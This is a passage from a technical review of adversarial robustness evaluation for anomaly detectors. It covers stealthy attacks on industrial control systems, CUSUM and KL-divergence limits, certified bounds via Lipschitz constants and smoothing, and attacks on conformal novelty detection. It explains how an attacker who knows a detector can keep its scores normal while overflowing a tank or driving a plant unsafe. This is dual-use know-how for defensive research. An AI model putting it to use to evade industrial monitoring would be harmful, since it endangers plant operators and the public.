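| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 24% | 41% | +1.5 | −1.4 |
| PGD, ε = 0.2 | 71% | 12% | +3.1 | −2.7 |

Resampling the data in ten-minute blocks gives a 95% interval of 1.3 to 1.7 for the normal shift at ε = 0.1. At that budget, the median normalised errors were:

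| Sensor | Normal, clean | Normal, attacked | Anomalies, clean | Anomalies, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank level | 0.0 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Inflow | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Pressure | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With one reading a second, the attack at ε = 0.1 would increase false alarms from about 860 to about 20,700 a day, while noise of the same size would increase them to about 1,200. The attack would also halve the share of anomalous moments that raise an alarm. Most of the change is in the tank level error, so the engineers should first check the tank sensor and the readings that the model uses to forecast the tank level.

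## What if the attack leaves the scores looking normal?

In the model report, the attacker uses PGD to move the score as far as possible, so a small shift counts in the detector's favour. An attacker who wants to overflow the tank has a different goal. In a *stealthy attack*, the attacker knows how the detector works and keeps its statistic within the normal range while doing damage. Two invented tests on the tank could therefore give the same score shift:

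| | Median score shift | Real level minus reported level |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a robust system | +0.1 | 0 cm |
| Successful stealthy attack | +0.1 | 30 cm |

When an attack leaves the scores looking normal, we can't distinguish it from normal operation by the scores alone. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed measuring the damage the attack causes instead.

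### A detection rate of zero at every threshold

Urbina and colleagues began with easy-to-catch attacks on a room-sized experimental water treatment plant, where a controller keeps the water's pH near 7 by switching an acid pump on and off. A false high reading kept the pump running and made the water dangerously acidic. Two detectors compared the readings with a model's predictions, and both raised an alarm. When the researchers tampered with the pump instead, only one detector raised an alarm. That detector also caught several random attacks, so its detection rate on an ROC curve would have been 100%.

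We can learn little from that result about an attacker who has studied the detector. Urbina and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model of the plant, the statistical test and the threshold τ. They also assume that the attacker controls a sensor or an actuator (a device such as a pump or valve) and can use it to do damage while keeping the statistic below τ. Finally, they assume that if the operator lowers τ, the attacker makes smaller changes to stay below the new value. The attack therefore never raises an alarm, so the detection rate is 0 at every threshold and the ROC curve is the same flat line for a good detector and a useless one.

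An ordinary ROC curve looks better only because the evaluator tests the same attacks at every threshold. Suppose τ is 6, every attacked moment scores 5.9, and 95% of normal moments score lower. AUROC is a high 0.95, but the detector misses every attacked moment. Lowering τ to 5 would catch this attack, but the attacker would then adjust the next one to score 4.9.

The attacker must know a lot about the detector, as in any white-box test, and one with an outdated value of τ could set off an alarm. Urbina and colleagues assume such a powerful attacker to find the worst case. Their assumption about control is more realistic for sensors than for actuators. Someone who falsifies a reading decides exactly what the detector receives, but someone who tampers with a generator has to predict how the power grid will respond, which also depends on customers' demand.

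### Damage against false alarms

The replacement is a graph with one point for each value of τ. The vertical axis shows the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time, such as the fall in pH per minute. The horizontal axis shows the expected time between false alarms, estimated from a test without attacks:

expected time between false alarms ≈ length of the test / number of false alarms

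Raising the threshold τ makes false alarms rarer but lets an attacker do more damage without being detected. One detector is better than another if it allows less damage for the same time between false alarms.

The time between false alarms is easier to interpret than a false positive rate. A rate of 0.1% means a false alarm about every 17 minutes if the detector makes a decision each second, but about every 17 hours if it makes one each minute. Some detectors wait for more evidence before deciding, so they have no fixed number of decisions per hour.

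Urbina and colleagues used the graph to compare two kinds of test. A *stateless* test looks at each prediction error separately and raises an alarm if it exceeds τ. A *stateful* test keeps track of past errors. The best-known example is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |eₖ| − b)

Here eₖ is the prediction error at step k, and b is an allowance that keeps S near zero in normal operation. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds τ, then resets S to zero.

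Suppose the model forecasts each tank level from the last reported one, so that small falsifications add up. Ignoring noise, a stateless test lets the reported level drift from the real one by up to τ at every step, or nτ after n steps. CUSUM limits the total drift to τ + nb. With one reading a second, the drift could reach 60 cm in a minute under a stateless threshold of 1 cm, but only 8 cm under a CUSUM threshold of 2 cm and an allowance of 0.1 cm.

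The comparison is fair only if both tests have the same false alarm rate. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) sets CUSUM and another common detector to the same rate before comparing how much error an undetected attacker can cause.

### Results from the water plant

In the plant's tank, the controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. An attacker who makes the reported level lag 0.3 m behind the real one can cause an overflow. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks on the tank, averaging 40 minutes each. The stateless test prevented an overflow only at very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented an overflow at a threshold that gave about one false alarm every 170 minutes.

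That last figure is uncertain because the attack-free test lasted only eight hours and contained about three false alarms at this threshold. If false alarms occur at random, that count is consistent with a true average time between them of anywhere from about 55 minutes to 13 hours.

The quality of the detector's model also mattered. A pH below 5 would damage the plant's filter membranes. An undetected attacker could lower the pH that far in less than three minutes if the detector used a linear model, but would need more than five minutes if it used a more complex nonlinear one. No model could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely, so the benefit was extra time for someone to notice the problem in another way.

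CUSUM also did better on network traffic recorded at a large working water facility, and in simulations of a power grid. In the grid simulations, the stateless test was better only at settings that caused a false alarm every few seconds.

The simulations also showed that damage depends on the plant's controller as well as the detector. A controller that responds only to the current error let an attacker hold the grid's frequency away from 60 Hz. A controller that also responds to the accumulated error eventually brought the frequency back, but the temporary deviation could still be large. A sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can permanently damage generators, so an evaluator who reported only the final deviation of zero would have missed this danger.

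### Attacks that match the normal alarm rate

A detector that never raises an alarm can look suspicious. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of stealthy attack. A *zero-alarm attack* keeps every score at or below τ, while a *hidden attack* raises alarms exactly as often as normal noise does.

Their detector adds up the squared residuals of all the sensors, after adjusting for each sensor's usual spread and for correlations between sensors. With two sensors and a false alarm rate of 5%, the alarm threshold τ is 5.99. An operator would expect about five alarms in 100 normal moments. If the moments are independent, the chance of no alarms at all is only 0.6%, so the absence of alarms could reveal a zero-alarm attack, but not a hidden attack, which keeps the alarm rate normal.

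However, the scores can differ widely even when the alarm rates match. Hashemi and colleagues simulated a zero-alarm attack that held every score at τ, and a hidden attack that held 95% of scores at τ and the other 5% at twice τ. The figures below follow from those settings.

| | Alarm rate | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 5% | 1.39 | 2.00 |
| Zero-alarm attack | 0% | 5.99 | 5.99 |
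| Hidden attack | 5% | 5.99 | 6.29 |

The hidden attack more than quadruples the median score without changing the alarm rate. A plot of the scores would reveal both attacks, because nearly all the scores during them are at a level that normal scores seldom reach. The simulated attacks kept scores this high because attacks with larger residuals generally do more damage. An attacker could imitate the normal spread of scores more closely, but would usually do less damage.

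Even an attack that reproduces the normal distribution of scores can leave traces in the residuals. Suppose a sensor's residuals follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is the squared residual. If an attack makes every residual positive without changing its size, every score stays the same. But the mean residual rises from 0 to about 0.8, and ten positive residuals in a row would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes a detector that monitors the signs of residuals. In a simulation of an unmanned ground vehicle, the detector caught hidden attacks that did not change CUSUM's alarm rate.

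The order of the scores can also expose an attack. Bonczek and Bezzo (2021), in *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, monitor the difference between each score and the one before it. In normal operation these differences average zero, have a known spread and change sign at a predictable rate. An attack that reproduces the overall distribution of scores but not their order can disrupt these patterns. They also describe a worst-case attack that would evade their detector, so this check restricts attackers but cannot catch every attack.

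No single check of this kind is enough. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) applies two statistical tests to the residuals, and each of two simulated attacks raised the alarm rate of only one test. Longer windows of data caught more hidden attacks but gave slower responses. This delay is one reason operators rely on alarm rates. Hashemi, Verdugo German and colleagues (2019), in *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection*, point out that a detector has to make a decision at every moment, and collecting enough scores to compare whole distributions would take too long. An evaluator with recorded data has time to make that comparison.

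### A limit on every possible detector

An attacker who evades one test may fail another, so it is useful to know how well *any* test could do. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between attacked and normal residuals. If p is the probability density of the attacked residuals and q that of the normal ones, then

D = ∫ p(x) · ln[p(x)/q(x)] dx

D measures how easily a detector could distinguish attacked data from normal data, whereas the Wasserstein distance measures how far scores move. D is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite if the attack regularly produces values that never occur in normal data.

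Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, give two standard inequalities for the sum of a detector's false alarm and miss rates. Rewritten in terms of recall r and the false positive rate f, they are

r − f ≤ √(D/2)

r − f ≤ 1 − ½e^(−D)

A detector that guesses at random has r = f, so r − f measures a detector's advantage over guessing. The limits apply to simple thresholds and large neural networks alike, because no rule can separate two sets of data by more than their distributions differ. Khazraei and Pajic (2022) state in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* that D is zero if and only if no detector can beat guessing.

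The limit applies only to the data used to calculate D. In the example where every residual becomes positive, D is 0 for the scores but ln 2, or 0.69, for the residuals, so a detector can find the attack if it receives the residuals but not if it receives only the scores. A second level gauge that the attacker can't reach might also reveal an attack that doesn't show in the original sensor's data.

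### A small Gaussian example

If normal residuals follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and an attack shifts their mean by μ without changing their spread, the integral reduces to

D = μ² / (2σ²)

Divergences add across independent readings, so a shift of 0.2 standard deviations gives D = 0.02 for one reading and 0.02n for n readings. The table compares the tighter of the two limits with the performance of the best possible test, which here is a threshold on the average residual.

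| Readings | D | Limit on r − f | Best possible r − f | Best recall at f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 41% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 64% |
| 600 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99.9% |

A single reading gives almost no sign of the attack, but ten minutes of readings taken once a second reveal it almost every time. It therefore matters whether a study limits D for the whole attack or for each time step. Khazraei and Pajic note that a limit per step lets the total grow steadily, so a detector may eventually find the attack. They instead require the total to stay below a fixed limit however long the attack lasts.

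### Short time spans

D is most informative over long periods. With a capped false positive rate, the best test's miss rate eventually falls roughly as e^(−D) as readings accumulate. Patil and colleagues warn that D may be a poor measure of stealth over short periods, when this approximation is less reliable. In the Gaussian example, the approximation gives a miss rate of 14% after 100 readings, but the best test at f = 5% has a miss rate of 36%. After 600 readings, both rates are tiny, but the approximation is still about 90 times too low.

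Two attacks with the same D can also differ in how easily a detector catches them. For example, the 100-reading attack in the table has D = 2, and so does an attack that confines its data to a region that contains 13.5% of normal data, without changing the relative frequencies inside that region.

| | Best possible r − f | Best recall at f = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 0.68 | 64% |
| Confined to a region | 0.86 | 37% |

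The confined attack is easier to catch if the operator tolerates many false alarms, but harder at a false positive rate of 5%. For a short attack, an evaluator should therefore not rely on D alone, but also report the detection rate of a strong test at the operator's false positive rate.

### Designing a detector against stealthy attacks

Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, use D to design detectors. The attacker they consider adds a constant error, or bias, to some of a system's sensors. For a given amount of damage, some combinations of biases are harder to detect. Their method adjusts how strongly the detector's model responds to new readings to make D as large as possible for the attack that is hardest to detect.

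A score shift doesn't measure the damage an attack does. In one test of the method on a simulated heating system with six rooms, two attacks caused similar errors in the estimated temperatures, but one kept the score above the threshold while the other raised it above the threshold only briefly. An evaluator who ranked the attacks by score would have rated the second as much milder.

In another test, the attacker introduced the bias gradually. The standard detector, a Kalman filter, took an average of 43.7 time steps to raise an alarm. Two of the new designs took 29.2 and 25.0 steps at the same false alarm rate of 0.5%. However, the new designs were sensitive to errors in the model of the building. When the simulated building differed from the model by 20%, the false alarm rate rose to 4% for the Kalman filter, 6% for the slower new design and 8% for the faster one.

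### Forecasting error under two detectors

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) measures damage as error in a forecast of one customer's electricity use. The attacker alters past readings to make the forecast worse while keeping the detector's score below its threshold. The paper compares two detectors, an autoencoder and one that uses the size of the forecast error. Each has its own version of the forecaster, trained to withstand attacks that evade that detector.

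| | Autoencoder | Forecast-error detector |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error per unit of attack size | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Average attack size | 634 | 236 |
| Average forecast error under attack | 225 | 108 |
| False alarms | 4–5 a month | 2–3 a year |

Without an attack, the average forecast error was about 46 for both forecasters. The autoencoder let through attacks nearly three times as large as the forecast-error detector did, so the total error under attack was about twice as high. It also raised roughly 20 times as many false alarms. On a graph of damage against time between false alarms, the forecast-error detector would be better on both axes. Anand and Pappas still conclude that the autoencoder is more robust, because each unit of attack caused less error.

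Error per unit of attack size is useful for judging how sensitive a forecaster is, but it is a poor way to compare detectors, because a detector is meant to limit how large an undetected attack can be.

### Does staying hidden limit the damage?

One reply to the objection is that an attacker who has to keep the score in its normal range can do only limited damage, because the readings must look physically plausible. The tank results support this, since CUSUM prevented a spill even though it never detected the attacks. Work by Hashemi and colleagues (2017) also supports it for zero-alarm attacks, since for plants that are stable without a controller, they could calculate a limited region that contains every state the attack could cause.

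Hidden attacks can exceed that limit. An alarm records only that a score exceeded τ, so during the 5% of moments when alarms are normal, the attacker can make the score as large as they like. The study tested scores of up to 100 times τ, and the range of possible plant states grew with no fixed bound. According to the study, a single threshold can't contain such an attacker. Checking the size of the scores during alarms would help a great deal, because normal noise almost never produces a score of 100 times τ.

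Other attacks can do unlimited damage even if evaluators examine every score and residual. Khazraei and Pajic proved this for certain plants that are unstable on their own but stable under control, as some aircraft are. An attacker who controls all the sensors can use false readings to hide a small deviation from the controller, and the plant's instability then makes the deviation grow. The attacker can push the plant as far as they like while keeping D as close to zero as they like. Similarly, Urbina and colleagues describe how an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can report exactly what the model expects while moving the plant into an unsafe state.

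A limit on scores therefore restricts damage in some systems but not all. It is most likely to do so when the plant is stable on its own, the attacker controls only some of the sensors, and the detector tracks accumulated errors as well as the size of each one. An evaluator should check these conditions before treating a small score shift as evidence of safety.

### What impact measures require

Measuring an attack's damage takes more information than measuring scores. In *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems*, Milošević, Sandberg and Johansson (2018) define impact as the highest probability, over a set period, that any critical quantity leaves its safe range. They limit the KL divergence of the residuals, so the estimate doesn't depend on which detector the operator uses. To calculate impact, an evaluator needs a model of the plant and its noise,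 the controller's rules, the critical quantities and their safe limits, and a description of what the attacker can change.

Many anomaly detection data sets, including the rover, satellite and server data in the study by Tariq and colleagues, contain only recorded readings and labels. A recording shows what happened when the controller received the original readings. If an evaluator changes a tank level in the recording, the pump's recorded behavior stays the same, so the data can't show whether the tank would have overflowed.

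Urbina and colleagues rate the options for each axis of their graph:

| | Time between false alarms | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data from a working plant | well suited | least suitable |
| Physical testbed | partly suitable | partly suitable |
| Simulation | least suitable | well suited |

Simulations often lack the irregularities in real data that cause false alarms. But an evaluator can simulate any attack, whereas on a testbed they have to avoid attacks that could injure people or break equipment. For example, the researchers couldn't test a stealthy attack that rapidly switched the plant's pumps on and off, because it would have damaged the pumps. An evaluator can combine real and simulated data by estimating false alarms from a plant's records and damage from a simulation of the same plant.

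Recorded data are enough to measure the harm when it is in the model's output. The electricity study could measure the extra forecasting error because it compared each forecast with the customer's recorded use, which the attack did not change. If a grid operator acted on a bad forecast, estimating the consequences would again require a model of the grid.

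## Can the largest possible score shift be bounded?

An evaluator can only measure the shift from attacks they have tried. If PGD raises a score by 1.5, the largest possible rise is at least 1.5, but a better attack might raise it by 3.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, ran into this problem with image classifiers that should have low confidence on unfamiliar images. A network's output can be completely flat around such images, so PGD gets stuck. Attacks transferred from other models sometimes worked where PGD had failed. Without them, the researchers would have significantly overestimated the robustness of some detectors.

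A *certified bound* is a proven upper limit on how far any attack within the budget can move the score. The true worst case therefore lies between the largest measured shift and this bound.

### The simplest bound

Suppose a detector's score S never changes by more than L per unit of change in the input. L is called a *Lipschitz constant*. For any change δ of length at most ε,

|S(x + δ) − S(x)| ≤ L · ε

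If a normal input scores 1.0, τ is 3.0 and L is 4, an attack of size 0.25 can raise the score to at most 2.0. No attack smaller than 0.5 can cause a false alarm. This limit, the margin divided by L, is the input's *certified radius*.

*Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* bounds the score shift for tabular data. Its network f learns to output −x for a normal input x, and the score is the length of f(x) + x. If f changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, the score changes by at most L + 1 per unit, because x itself adds 1. The proof takes L as given, and Hojjati and Armanfard likewise assume that ARTA's score has a Lipschitz constant, so neither bound can be computed until its constant is known. Hojjati and Armanfard also state that their bound does not guarantee global robustness.

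Multiplying the constants of the network's layers is an easy way to get an upper limit on L, but the product is usually far too large. Suppose one layer triples horizontal changes and leaves vertical ones alone, while the next does the opposite. Each has a constant of 3, so the product is 9, but together they only triple any change.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) reviews a decade of work on networks that avoid this problem by keeping every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 or below, so that the product is also at most 1. Adding a penalty during training gets close to this limit but doesn't guarantee it, so most methods build the limit into the formula for the weights. The standard attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so this approach requires changing them.

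### A detector with a known constant

Béthune, Novello and colleagues built an anomaly detector this way in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023). Their network estimates how far an input lies inside or outside the region of normal data. To train it without real anomalies, they generate random points, move them towards the network's current boundary, and teach the network to separate them from normal data. Since L is 1, an attack of size ε moves the score by at most ε.

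The same limit gives a *certified AUROC*. In the worst case, every normal score rises by ε and every anomaly score falls by ε, which closes the gap between them by 2ε:

certified AUROC = P(anomaly score − normal score > 2ε)

The paper's printed formula shifts the scores in the opposite direction, which would raise AUROC, but the AUROC values it reports fall, as they should. In the earlier bell-curve example, a budget and an L of 1 each would guarantee an AUROC of at least 0.82.

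Béthune and colleagues trained a separate detector for each class of images and averaged the results:

| Budget ε | Handwritten digits, certified AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10, certified AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5 | 57.4 |
| 8/255 | 93.2 | 53.1 |
| 16/255 | 89.9 | 48.8 |
| 36/255 | 78.4 | 38.4 |
| 72/255 | 57.5 | 22.5 |

These budgets limit the length of the whole change, not the change to each pixel. A change of length 72/255 spread evenly over a 784-pixel digit alters each pixel by about 2.6/255. Changing every pixel by 8/255 produces a change about three times as long.

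Certified AUROC also varied widely around the averages, depending on which digit was treated as normal. At 72/255, it was 96.2% for 0 but 14.1% for 2. The proof can't rule out an attack that reduces AUROC to 14.1%, but this doesn't show that such an attack exists.

On CIFAR-10 the detector was weak even without an attack, with an AUROC of 57.4% against 64.8% for Deep SVDD, an older neural detector. With cats as normal images and dogs as anomalies, its AUROC barely exceeded 55%. Béthune and colleagues point out that straight-line distance between pixel values poorly measures how different two photographs are. A guarantee based on that distance can therefore be correct but not very useful.

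### Following intervals through the network

Bitterwolf and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values an attacker could give each pixel, then calculates the possible range of each unit in the next layer, and so on to the output. For example, if pixel a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and pixel b between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes 2a − b must lie between 0.5 and 1.1.

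The ranges can be too wide because interval arithmetic does not track how units depend on each other. If two units both copy pixel a, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width can build up over many layers. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained their networks, called GOOD, to keep the final bound small.

Their detectors treat low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar image, so an attacker tries to raise the confidence. The table shows how well classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 distinguished its images from those of CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The attacker could change each pixel of the unfamiliar images by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

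| Training | Clean AUROC (%) | Attacked AUROC (%) | Guaranteed AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| ACET, a form of adversarial training | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| GOOD, bound applied to 80% of unfamiliar training images | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, bound applied to all of them | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

For the third detector, the worst case lies between about 42% and 48%. The range is approximate because the attacks used 1,000 images and the guarantees used the full test set. ACET's worst case could be anywhere from 0% to 74.5%. It may well be the most robust of the four detectors, but that can't be determined from these figures.

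GOOD's guarantees were sometimes looser than this. For a digit classifier faced with handwritten letters, the AUROC under attack was 53.8%, while the guaranteed AUROC was 3.3%. The guarantee had little effect on ordinary accuracy: the third detector classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as with standard training. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) presents a later method that provides guarantees with almost no loss in accuracy or clean detection.

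### Percentile smoothing

Lipschitz and interval bounds require access to the network's layers. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, introduced a method that works with any model that outputs a number. They developed it for systems that locate objects in photographs, but it applies directly to anomaly scores:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in the input and calculate the score. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.
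2. Use the median of the noisy scores as the new anomaly score.
3. For an attack of length up to ε, calculate two percentiles, Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ).
4. Read off the noisy clean scores at those percentiles. The attacked median must lie between them.

With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, ε/σ is 0.5. Since Φ(−0.5) = 0.31 and Φ(0.5) = 0.69, the attacked score lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the noisy clean scores. If those percentiles are 1.1 and 1.6 and the median is 1.3, the attack can raise the score by at most 0.3 or lower it by at most 0.2.

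The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of the clean input and those of the attacked input, which form two identical clouds with centres at most ε apart. This limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between them. In the example, 69% of the clean copies score below 1.6. At least Φ(0.5 − 0.5), or 50%, of the attacked copies must also score below 1.6, so their median can't exceed 1.6.

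The same calculation gives the certified radius. If the threshold τ is at the 95th percentile of a normal input's noisy scores, no attack shorter than 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 0.82 can cause a false alarm.

Earlier smoothing methods used the mean instead of the median. That works for classifiers, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, but many anomaly scores have no upper limit. A few noisy copies with enormous scores could raise the mean by any amount, so the bound would be infinite.

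Estimating percentiles from a sample also limits the radius an evaluator can certify. If all 1,000 noisy scores are below τ, the evaluator can be 99.9% confident only that τ is above roughly the 99.3rd percentile. With σ = 0.5, the largest certifiable radius is therefore about 1.23.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same percentile, but strong noise can also hide the anomaly. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* identifies this as a major limitation of using smoothing to detect defects in product photographs.

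The bounds can also be very loose. In tests by Chiang and colleagues, smoothing lowered an object detector's average precision from 48.7% to 31.9% and guaranteed only 4.2% under attack. An actual attack reduced recall by just 1.1%, so they concluded that the bound was probably loose. However, their attack took only 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy samples, so a stronger attack might have closed some of the gap. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this looseness by accounting for how sharply a classifier's output can change near each input.

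### Allowing for shifts in timing

Straight-line distance suits time series poorly because delaying a signal by one step can change many readings. Liu and colleagues instead use dynamic time warping (DTW) distance, which aligns the series before comparing them, and provide the first certificate for this distance.

Their theorem starts with the radius r from percentile smoothing. For each reading, it then finds the highest and lowest clean readings within a few time steps, which form an envelope around the series. A change inside the envelope might be only a shift in timing, so it could have a DTW distance close to zero. Let R be the length of the largest change that stays inside the envelope. If r is no larger than R, the certified DTW radius is 0. If r is larger, the theorem gives a radius of

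√(M² + r² − R²) − M

where M is the largest change the envelope allows at any single time step.

This formula is too generous, as a short example shows:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reading | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attacked reading | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The straight-line distance between the two series is 4. If DTW can match readings up to one step apart, the DTW distance is 2, R is √5 and M is 1. With r = 3.9, the formula gives a radius of 2.35, which should cover this attack. But the straight-line distance of 4 is greater than r, so smoothing offers no guarantee against it.

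The proof assumes that the smallest perturbation that takes a series out of the envelope puts the whole excess into one time step, but spreading the excess over several steps requires a smaller perturbation. A safe radius is r − R, or 1.66 here, because the attacked series is no further from the envelope than its DTW distance, and no point in the envelope is further than R from the clean series. Both formulas are positive whenever r exceeds R, so the correction reduces the published radii but not the share of inputs with a nonzero radius.

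Some published radii also exceed the sampling limit. With 1,000 samples, 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5, no radius should be above about 1.23, but the results include radii of up to 2.35. The paper's confidence formula counts one sample too many, which would remove the limit and may explain these values.

### What smoothing cost, and what it gained

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors (COUTA, TimesNet and DeepSVDDTS) on eight data sets, including spacecraft, server, water and credit card data. Without an attack, smoothing raised point-adjusted F1 in 13 of the 24 combinations and lowered it in 11. These five show the range:

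| Data and detector | F1, original | F1, smoothed | AUROC, original | AUROC, smoothed | Inputs with a nonzero radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP, COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 51% |
| MSL, COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 0.993 | 0.966 | 56% |
| Water, TimesNet | 0.778 | 0.550 | 0.997 | 0.974 | 99% |
| Water, DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.764 | 0.907 | 99% |
| Credit card, COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 99.9% |

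Brau and colleagues point out that a certified decision is stable but not necessarily correct. In the credit card result, for example, nearly every input had a certified radius, but the smoothed detector ranked anomalies below normal inputs most of the time.

Longer windows weakened the certificates. For COUTA on the server data, the share of inputs with a nonzero radius fell from 93% with windows of 10 time steps to 41% with windows of 200. Letting DTW match readings further apart in time also reduced the share, because it widens the envelope and increases R.

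The paper's headline result is an F1 gain of up to 18.7 percentage points under attack. This came from the UCR-1 data set, where F1 was 0.948 with the new defence and 0.761 with an older certified defence based on straight-line distance. The attacker's DTW budget was 1.0, while the largest certified radius listed for COUTA on any of the four data sets in this test was 0.53. The certificate therefore doesn't guarantee the gain, and a better attack might remove it.

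F1 is also an odd headline metric for this method. Percentile smoothing gives an upper and a lower limit on every input's score, and the distance between them measures the largest possible shift. Liu and colleagues use these limits to check whether an alarm could change, then report radii, F1 and AUROC. Reporting the typical distance between the limits for normal inputs and anomalies would show how far an attack could move the scores.

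### How much protection does a certificate give?

A certificate covers changes only up to a certain size under a particular distance measure. Tariq and colleagues let an attacker change every standardised reading by 0.1. Over a window of 50 time steps from 25 sensors, these changes can have a Euclidean length of about 3.5. This is nearly three times 1.23, the largest length that can be certified with 1,000 samples and σ = 0.5. Certifying 3.5 with the same number of samples would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 1.4, which is larger than the normal variation in the readings.

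A smoothing certificate also applies only to the smoothed detector, so the original detector's score could still move further than the bound allows. An operator who wants the guarantee has to score 1,000 noisy copies of each input and compare their median with τ. Each bound holds with 99.9% confidence, so a plant that makes one decision a second could have about 86 invalid bounds a day. Using 99.999% confidence and 2,000 samples, as Chiang and colleagues did, would reduce this to about one a day but double the computation.

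### Attacks on a promised false discovery rate

Some detectors have a different guarantee, a limit on the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Conformal Novelty Detection* (Zhang, Pournaderi and colleagues, 2025) attacks two such detectors, AdaDetect and a method by Bates and colleagues.

Both compare each test input's score with those of normal inputs held back for calibration. The result is a *conformal p-value*:

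p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that look more anomalous) / (1 + number of calibration inputs)

If two of 99 calibration inputs look more anomalous than the test input, p is 0.03. To keep the false discovery rate below α, the detector then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all m test inputs. It sorts their p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

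The guarantee holds for any score distribution, but it requires normal test inputs to be *exchangeable* with the calibration inputs, meaning that swapping them would make no statistical difference. An attacker who alters normal test inputs breaks this assumption.

Zhang and colleagues first considered an attacker who knows the detector and which test inputs are normal. The attacker trains a classifier on the correct labels, then searches for the smallest change to each of some normal inputs that makes the classifier label it anomalous. For this case they proved an upper limit on the false discovery rate under attack. They then developed a practical attack for someone who can only query the detector's decisions, and this attack did almost as much damage.

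The attacks significantly increased the false discovery rate on both synthetic and real data, while the detectors still found most of the anomalies. Suppose a detector raises 100 alarms, 10 of them false, and an attacker adds 30 more false alarms. The share of false alarms rises from 10% to 31%, but recall stays the same. The attacker only needs to change the test inputs, not the training or calibration data.
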